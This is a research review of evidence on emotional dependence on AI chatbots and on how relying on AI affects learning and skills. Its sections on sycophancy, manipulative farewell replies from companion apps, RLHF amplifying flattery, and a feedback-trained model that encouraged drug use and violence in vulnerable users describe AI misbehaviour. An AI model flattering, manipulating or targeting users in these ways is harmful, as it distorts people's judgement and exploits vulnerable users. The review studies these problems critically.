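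Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at more ordinary requests for advice. In about 6% of the sampled conversations, users asked what they should do in their personal lives, and 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere. Others may have had support without mentioning it. A woman asking whether to accept a job offer, for example, has no particular reason to tell Claude that she has already talked to her husband.

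Most people who relied heavily on Claude seemed to have some other support. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user either lacked other support or had rejected it. In most, the user had some human support, and Claude filled the gaps in it.

### People and outcomes missing from the records

Classifiers can detect dependence only when it shows in what people type. A man who chats about football every night may be miserable when the service is down, but if he never mentions it, his conversations look like those of any other fan. People who complain about message limits are easier to count, though they may be no more dependent.

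A company's records can also hide dependence when a person uses several products. A teenager who spends ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and three hours on Character.AI appears in OpenAI's records as a light user. If she leaves ChatGPT for a companion app, her apparent dependence in those records falls to zero.

The OpenAI and Anthropic studies are also a poor guide to products from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Character.AI, which may attract different people and respond to them differently. Anthropic says that products built for role play or companionship may show very different patterns. Claude's training discourages romantic and sexual role play, which partly explains why few people use it for companionship.

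None of these studies reports on minors. OpenAI's study of emotional use excluded people who said they were under 18, and Claude is open only to adults. The records probably include some children who lied about their age, but these children are counted as adults, so the records don't show how they differ from other users. OpenAI reported how much of ChatGPT's use came from people over 35 in the second quarter of 2026, and it could in principle also report rates of emotional reliance by age group.

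The studies also provide little evidence about what happens to users after months of use. OpenAI followed heavy users' conversations for up to three months but surveyed users only in mid-November 2024, so it couldn't tell whether they had become lonelier. To find out, a company would have to survey the same people several times about their sleep, friendships and work, and link the answers to their use.

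### Why outsiders want access

Both companies have published the instructions for their classifiers, so a university team can test them on chats that volunteers donate. Such tests are useful, but they can't show how often the classifiers are wrong across all ChatGPT or Claude chats, because people who donate chats may differ from those who don't. With access to a representative sample from users who consent, outsiders could check the labels against human judgement, apply the same definition to several products and find out how users fare later. They could also publish results that a company might prefer to withhold.

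The companies' concern for privacy is reasonable. The Claude conversations included accounts of abuse and suicidal thoughts, and removing a name may not disguise someone who has described her job, illness and divorce. Automated analysis limits what the companies can learn, but OpenAI and Anthropic say it lets them study such conversations without staff reading them.

But privacy doesn't rule out following people over time. OpenAI did so for its heavy users by keeping only labels, and outside researchers could give a company classifiers to run and get back totals for large groups. This would still require safeguards, since a "potentially dependent" label on someone's account is sensitive even without the conversation, and a company could use it either to help that person or to sell them a subscription.

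## Which features encourage people to depend on an assistant?

Company records can show which users seem attached to a chatbot, but not what made them attached. To find the cause, researchers have to change a feature and see whether people respond differently, as they have done with flattery, a warm manner, memory and replies that discourage people from leaving. The best evidence is on a warm, relationship-seeking manner, which made people slightly sadder to end their conversations but did not improve their wellbeing. Constant availability may matter just as much, but it is harder to test on its own.

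### Constant availability

A chatbot is available at any hour, including when friends are asleep, at work or tired of hearing about the same problem, and users can talk to it without risking embarrassment or being a burden. Shi and colleagues argue that this gradually changes people's choices, because after several good experiences with a chatbot that never seems tired or distracted, turning to a person who might be both feels like more effort than it used to.

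Constant availability could plausibly encourage dependence, but Shi and colleagues did not test this, since everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial they draw on had constant access to ChatGPT. The American trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks comes closer, but participants lost all the product's other features too. A direct test would give two randomly chosen groups the same chatbot and block one group's access overnight.

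Availability is also unlikely to create dependence by itself. Search engines are available at all hours, and few people become attached to them. Round-the-clock access probably matters mostly because it lets a chatbot's other features affect people more often.

### Sycophancy

Flattery could encourage dependence in two ways. People may enjoy it and return to the assistant for more, and it may damage the relationships they would otherwise rely on. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for both effects.

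They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This second comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people, because the choice of posts set the human figure at zero, and almost any other judge would have looked more lenient. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

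Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Compared with people who got disapproving replies, those who got flattering ones rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

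The imagined quarrels affected people's judgement more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a strongly disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the disapproving chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have preferred the flattering chatbot partly because they disliked the scolding one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody independently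 judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The experiments also don't show that sycophancy causes dependence, despite the paper's title. After one conversation, people said they were more likely to use the chatbot again, but people can return to a service because they like it, without depending on it. To show dependence, a study would have to follow users for months and find that those with the flattering chatbot had more trouble doing without it.

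Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, and a warm, friendly tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. For designers, this suggests that a chatbot can be kind without telling people they are right, and that it can still mislead them by taking their side even if its wording is cold.

### A warm manner and claimed feelings

When a chatbot jokes, expresses sympathy or shares something about itself, people may respond with habits from friendship, such as being reluctant to leave. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues tested this by varying how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

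The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Users can't easily override it by asking the model to behave differently. The researchers set an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to five levels, from cold and formal, through its normal behaviour, to intensely relationship-seeking. At the higher levels, the model used more humour, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed more interest in the user. The table compares people who used the two warmer versions with people who used the two colder ones.

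| Rating on a 100-point scale | Difference with warmer versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) |

The warmer versions brought no lasting gain in wellbeing, and their appeal faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations rose faster among people with the warmer versions. A company that compares two personalities for a day would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the warmer one a month later and miss the growing attachment.

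Attachment was strongest at the moderately warm setting, because the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model fell between the trial's normal and moderately warm settings. Companies looking for the most likeable personality could easily choose one close to the personality that produces the most attachment.

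These effects are modest, and feeling sad when a chat ends is very different from being unable to cope without the AI. The one test of behaviour also gave less clear results than the ratings. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But the rate was about the same overall for the warmer and colder versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one.

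The trial also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether an assistant's claims to have feelings create more attachment than its jokes or its curiosity about the user. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of voice on dependence.

### Memory, and grief over changed models

A chatbot that remembers details such as a user's job or divorce is harder to replace, because the user would have to tell a rival product everything again. It may also feel more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats and others a model that could not. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But memory moved them only 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and it had little effect on attachment and none on wellbeing.

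A warm manner may make a chatbot seem personalised in much the same way that memory does. Among people whose model had no access to earlier chats, the warmer versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the colder ones. However, a month of short conversations gives a chatbot little to remember, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same product for three years.

Users' reactions to changes in a familiar chatbot suggest that continuity can matter a great deal in longer relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises research on what happened when Replika removed erotic role play and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Reddit posts became more negative after both changes. The Replika posts also showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, and some users wrote as if their companion's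 whole personality had gone. With both products, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were the most likely to show poor mental health and to want the old version back.

In the same research, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and they expected to mourn only a pet more. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in their lives. This difference fits the distinction between companions and assistants, but people who chose Replika may have felt less close to others before they installed it.

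Distress at losing a chatbot is part of emotional dependence, so these accounts are good evidence that such dependence exists, but they don't show how common it is. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI, which had more than 27,000 members. Coping with updates and loss was one of six main themes, and many members reported less loneliness and better mental health.

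People join that forum because they have such a relationship, and someone indifferent to GPT-5 has little reason to post there. Reddit also gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, and a moving account of loss is likely to attract votes. If a tenth of those posts described grief, that wouldn't mean a tenth of members or of ChatGPT users were grieving. Dividing the forum's 27,000 members by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't show how common attachment is either, because some members may only be curious and most people attached to a chatbot have probably never heard of the forum.

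### Messages that discourage leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, which gives the software a chance to reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that between 11% and 23% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The researchers had a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and counted the replies that used guilt, pressure, curiosity or imaginary physical restraint to delay the user. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the wellbeing companion Flourish, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for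 the other five apps.

These rates don't prove that the companies wrote the replies or wanted them. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users create many of Character.AI's characters. A character written as a possessive vampire may refuse to let go of someone's arm because such characters behave that way in fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a plainer neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

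| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something it still wants to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
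| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14 times, which is accurate, but the baseline was close to zero. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds. Curiosity explained much of its effect, while people answered some of the other manipulative replies out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. Among 250 conversations in which people kept typing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters included another statement that they were leaving, and many people were being polite.

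The reply that hinted at something more kept people longest and did not make them want to quit the app any more than before, so customer complaints are unlikely to stop companies from using this kind of reply.

De Freitas argues in his later paper that pleading replies exploit people's urge to look after someone in distress. His experiment gives that idea little support so far, because guilt did not explain why people stayed. But participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt may be stronger after a year. The experiments measured a single session, so they don't show whether people came back the next day or became dependent. The results may also not apply to phone notifications, which reach people who have already left.

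### How training can produce flattery and clinging

A company can produce a flattering chatbot without intending to. After a model has learned to write, companies commonly train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often.

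Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how this can magnify a small bias. In a standard version of the method, the scores are set so that:

chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose users state a false belief, and before this training the model agrees with them in 30% of its replies and corrects them in the rest. The people comparing replies lean slightly towards agreement, preferring it 60% of the time. The formula then gives agreeing replies a score about 0.41 higher. If all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another, the effect of training is:

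odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × e^(β × difference in scores)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. The results are:

| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

In this example, nobody asked for flattery, and people preferred the correction four times in ten. Real replies differ in many other ways, so real training won't follow the table exactly. But in their computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. The effect is smaller when a model almost never agrees with the user before this training, because there are few agreeing replies to reinforce. The problem is therefore likely to arise in personal advice, where a model can plausibly take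 either side in a quarrel.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training scores, which weakened the influence of its main training signal.

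However, the update can't explain everything. In March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the new model, but the company overruled them after tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who defended tracking return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often do, but counting return visits doesn't distinguish people who find a chatbot useful from people who can't stay away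 from it.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it behaved normally with the rest. The model could easily identify the vulnerable users because their background information hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people give subtler clues, but they may reveal far more over months of conversation.

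Tuning a product for longer conversations can encourage clinging in a similar way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app company Chai did this. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Chai trained a reward model to predict this, and the app generated several possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users returned.

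That scoring favors "Wait, one more thing" over "sleep well" as a reply to someone going to bed, because "sleep well" ends the conversation. The company can therefore end up with manipulative replies without deciding to manipulate anyone. Yet in the farewell study two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps that used them. It may have changed its methods by then, but tuning for engagement evidently isn't enough to predict which apps will pressure users to stay.

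### Which features could be removed?

De Freitas thinks designers should not try to prevent attachment, because it can do people good. He would keep constant availability, empathy and validation, and remove guilt appeals, simulated distress and talk of restraining the user. The experiments on relief from loneliness give his view some support. People in them felt better mainly because they felt heard, and a chatbot without any warmth might lose that benefit. However, Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions lifted mood only temporarily, and by only 2.5 points out of 100.

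Manipulative farewells are the easiest feature to give up, since people did not enjoy them and Flourish did without them. The only exception should be emergencies, because a chatbot should not simply say goodbye to someone who has just described a plan for suicide.

Validation is harder to assess, because De Freitas counts it as a benefit while Cheng and colleagues found that it can distort people's judgement. Both can be right if they mean different things by validation. A chatbot could tell a man that it makes sense to feel hurt by his girlfriend without telling him he was right to read her messages, although the trouble with neutral replies suggests that some users would still hear approval.

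Designers could probably also remove a chatbot's claims to have feelings or a past, such as a lonely childhood, since it can be funny and kind without them. A trial that removed only those claims would show whether users become less attached and whether they also feel less comforted.

The case against chatbot memory is weaker. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit what chatbots remember between emotional conversations, but the only trial of memory found that it had little effect on attachment. Such a limit would also make a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening explain her husband's death each time.

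Availability involves the hardest trade-off. A chatbot that closes at night would be less likely to become a nighttime habit, but it would also be unavailable to people in distress who have nobody to call.

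## Does relying on AI weaken people's own skills and judgement?

People who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less than people who do it themselves. Randomised trials have found this in mathematics, reading and programming. In other trials, students who could use AI learned as much as those who couldn't, or more, especially when they asked it to explain things. There is much less evidence that AI weakens skills people already have. Accepting an AI's wrong answers is a separate problem from losing skills, since it can happen to an expert the first time she uses a chatbot.

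### How often people accept wrong answers

In a narrow sense, which Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, over-reliance means acting on AI's mistakes. Two rates measure how well someone tells good answers from bad ones:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers given

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers given

Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant 100 questions and it gets 80 right. She accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance rate is 15/20, or 75%, and her under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. Her checking achieves very little. If she had accepted everything, she would have had 80 right answers. Instead she has at most 81, the 76 she accepted plus the five mistakes she caught, if she corrected them all.

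Each rate is misleading without the other. Someone who rejects every AI answer has an over-reliance rate of 0%, and so does someone who spots every mistake. The rates also don't show how many mistakes a person accepts. If a better assistant got 98 answers right and the pharmacist still accepted three-quarters of the wrong ones, her over-reliance rate would be the same, but she would accept one or two mistakes instead of 15.

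Neither rate measures learning. A student who copies 100 correct answers has accepted no wrong ones but may be no better at the subject than before.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

The best-known experiment on this took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report that nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4 or with no AI. One chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The students had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

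During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this loss, but the students who used it did no better than those who had never had AI, despite their much higher practice grades. Good marks on AI-assisted work are therefore a poor guide to learning, even when the AI gives only hints.

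GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer experiments have found similar losses among adults. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials in which 1,222 Americans solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three questions. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The researchers then tested everyone without AI.

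| Experiment | Test without AI | Score after using AI | Score of comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first trial | 3 fraction problems | 57% | 74% | 0.45 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 3 fraction problems | 71% | 77% | 0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third trial | 3 reading questions | 76% | 89% | 0.42 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on the new code library | 50% | 67% | 0.74 SD |

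The first fractions trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before anyone had access to AI. The difference fell by more than half, to 0.20 SD, which is the better estimate.

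Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, which they treat as a sign of giving up. In the first trial, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and the comparison group skipped 11%. In the reading trial the figures were 8% and 1%. In the more careful fractions trial they were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

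Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, but the people with AI had practised less and may also have been less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. Another possibility is that people were annoyed to lose the assistant and, because their pay didn't depend on their answers, had little reason to try hard anyway. They were tested immediately afterwards, so the trials can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

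People's scores seemed to depend on what they asked the AI to do. In the second fractions trial, 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers, and they scored 65% on the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who had it but didn't use it scored 89%, well above people who never had it. This suggests that more capable or determined people were more likely to work without it.

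Among the programmers, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and which supported Shen's research. Someone who learns a library by letting AI write the code may therefore be worse at noticing when that code is wrong, and so more likely to accept it. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

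Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that people who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts scored at least 65% on average, while those who left the coding or debugging to AI scored below 40%. Each of these groups had only two to seven members, so the findings are mainly useful as ideas to test in larger trials. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate.

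### Why some students learn more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. These students scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later.

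The result a week later narrowly missed statistical significance. Some students broke the rules during the first test, though none did in the second. Those who'd had AI broke them more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

One likely reason for the different results is what students did with the time they saved. In this experiment most students used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes early can stop studying. Time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the programmers with AI worked almost as long as the others and still learned less.

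The undergraduates also mostly used ChatGPT to help them understand. Among those who used it, 61% had it explain things or comment on their work, and only 9% just had it do the work. That 9% handed in much better essays than students without AI, but they had no advantage when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. This fits the pattern in the other studies, although the group was only about seven people.

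Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials in which students learned with AI and were tested without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. This shows that AI can help people learn, but it isn't a good estimate of how using ChatGPT for homework affects teenagers' learning, because the trials included specially designed tutors and supervised lessons. Their results ranged from the Turkish students' loss to a gain of 0.86 SD among engineering students who used a structured set of prompts.

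In other studies, ordinary access to AI has made little difference to exam results on average. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had students learn some Esperanto and found that using ChatGPT made no overall difference to their exam scores, although students who pasted more questions into it did worse. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a university course on mathematical proofs, students given early access to an AI system scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but no better or worse on an exam taken without it.

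### Homework over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to three school years of records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. It compared how students' results changed after they started using AI with the results of students who never used it. After six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%.

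The loss was concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks, presumably because AI did the homework for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them on exams.

This is worrying evidence, but the students chose when to start using AI. If a boy lost interest in school and downloaded a chatbot in the same month that his marks began to slip, his falling marks would look like an effect of the chatbot. The estimated loss is also surprisingly large, at about 0.7 SD relative to the spread of marks in a single subject, more than three times the loss in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues found that losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach full size. But few students used AI before 2024, so this estimate depends on a small group of early adopters who may have been unusual.

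American data also suggest that students are skipping practice. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. It compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, learning time on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, but did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the change disappeared when students worked under supervision.

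That pattern is hard to explain without AI, since a general decline in attention would have affected the graph problems and the supervised work too. It is better evidence of outsourcing than of harm, because spending less time on a problem isn't always harmful. But *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, reports that the same research also found a lasting negative effect on later supervised questions.

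AI companies can't easily tell from their usage data whether relying on AI weakens people's skills and judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data capture the use of existing skills much better than the learning of new ones. Anthropic found in its own data that Claude can speed up some tasks by 80%, but those were tasks people already knew how to do. For example, a company could see that a junior programmer finished her work by lunchtime, but not that she hadn't understood it.

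### Tutors that withhold answers

If students learn less because they get answers too easily, a chatbot that gives hints should help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to use an AI tool in ways meant to support learning, for example with answers withheld or note-taking required, while others used the same tool freely. In four experiments, the guided learners later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher. In the fifth, a programming tutor taught students no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT reduced copying but did not improve exam scores.

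Studies also need to compare these tutors with no AI, because a gain over ordinary ChatGPT may only cancel out the loss that ordinary ChatGPT causes, as it did in Turkey. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) made this comparison in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, half of which used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for half of their lessons over eight weeks. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%. An outside organisation tested the pupils, and those in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher than the others.

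Google was testing its own product, though the independent test makes the result more credible. The bigger problem is that the gain may also have come from teachers planning the lessons, pupils working in pairs, and each class discussing the material afterwards. No class did all this with an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the product withholding answers.

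The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. Its researchers, who include two members of the Turkish team, helped university teachers build AI tools for their own courses. Most of the teachers required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD compared with courses that had to wait a term for the tools. But the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different designs, and teachers who spend weeks rethinking a course may improve it in other ways too.

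Students also have to be willing to use such a tutor. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) reports that Chinese students under time pressure resisted sequences of questions they couldn't skip, and recommends first giving students a quick sense of direction. A student with work due the next day can leave a tutor that keeps asking questions and open an app that just gives answers. Switching was much harder for the pupils in Sierra Leone, who were sharing a device in class.

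### The brain-recording study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT's Media Lab, seems to offer more direct evidence of harm. The researchers recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a final session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who went from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed some of these effects, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

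The brain recordings are weak evidence for that conclusion. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a study would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also note that the original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the recordings and didn't clearly explain how they corrected for this. Without correction, about 50 of 1,000 tests would appear significant by chance at the usual threshold. Lower connectivity could also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought.

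The finding about quotation is more believable but less alarming, since people can't be expected to remember sentences they didn't write. The search-engine users quoted their essays as well as people with no tool did, which doesn't fit the idea that cognitive debt grows with every kind of help. Participants also returned to earlier topics in the final session, so familiarity may have affected the results. The study is reasonable evidence that people remember little of an essay ChatGPT wrote for them, but not that using ChatGPT damages the brain.

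### Children who already struggle at school

In Common Sense Media's June 2026 census, 56% of children who had a hard time focusing on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children. Among children who found mathematics hard to learn, 55% used it that often, compared with 46% of those who didn't. These gaps could arise if AI use weakened concentration and mathematical skill.

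However, children who struggle with mathematics also have more reason to ask for help. Children with private tutors may find school harder than average too, but that wouldn't show that tutors make children worse at mathematics. The census also counted children who asked for another explanation of long division together with those who photographed their worksheets and copied the answers. In a study of 666 people, summarised in *PAUSE*, those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, but weaker thinkers may also have had more reason to use it.

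It is still unclear whether struggling children have more to lose from AI. Liu and colleagues suspect that students with fewer academic resources are the most vulnerable. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most from Gemini. In China, however, high achievers lost more than others, perhaps because they had been getting more out of their homework.

### The calculator objection

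Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, which does them no harm because they have calculators. Perhaps people will also lose other skills to AI without being worse off.

For adults, this is often a good argument. It holds when the tool is nearly always right and available, and the person doesn't need the skill for anything else. A programmer who forgets the exact wording of a command loses almost nothing, and Anthropic expects that kind of knowledge to matter less as AI tools spread. But if she forgets how to find a bug, she can no longer check the code AI writes for her. How much this matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. If she accepts 75% of the AI's mistakes, she would accept about 150 in 1,000 answers from an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time, but probably no more than one from an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000.

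Experienced people may even improve by working with AI. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not that of junior lawyers. Seniors may know enough to learn from a good draft that juniors may simply accept.

The argument is weaker for personal judgement, where advice is hard to check. Someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel may never learn how good its advice is or how well they would have managed alone. None of these trials tested whether people who do this get worse at handling quarrels, so the worry is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

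The objection has a more basic problem when applied to children who are still learning, because they don't yet have the skill and later skills may depend on it. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions look like an ideal job for a calculator, but a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. A more accurate AI wouldn't solve this. In the fractions trials, the researchers gave the AI the correct answer to every problem, and people who used it still did worse afterwards.

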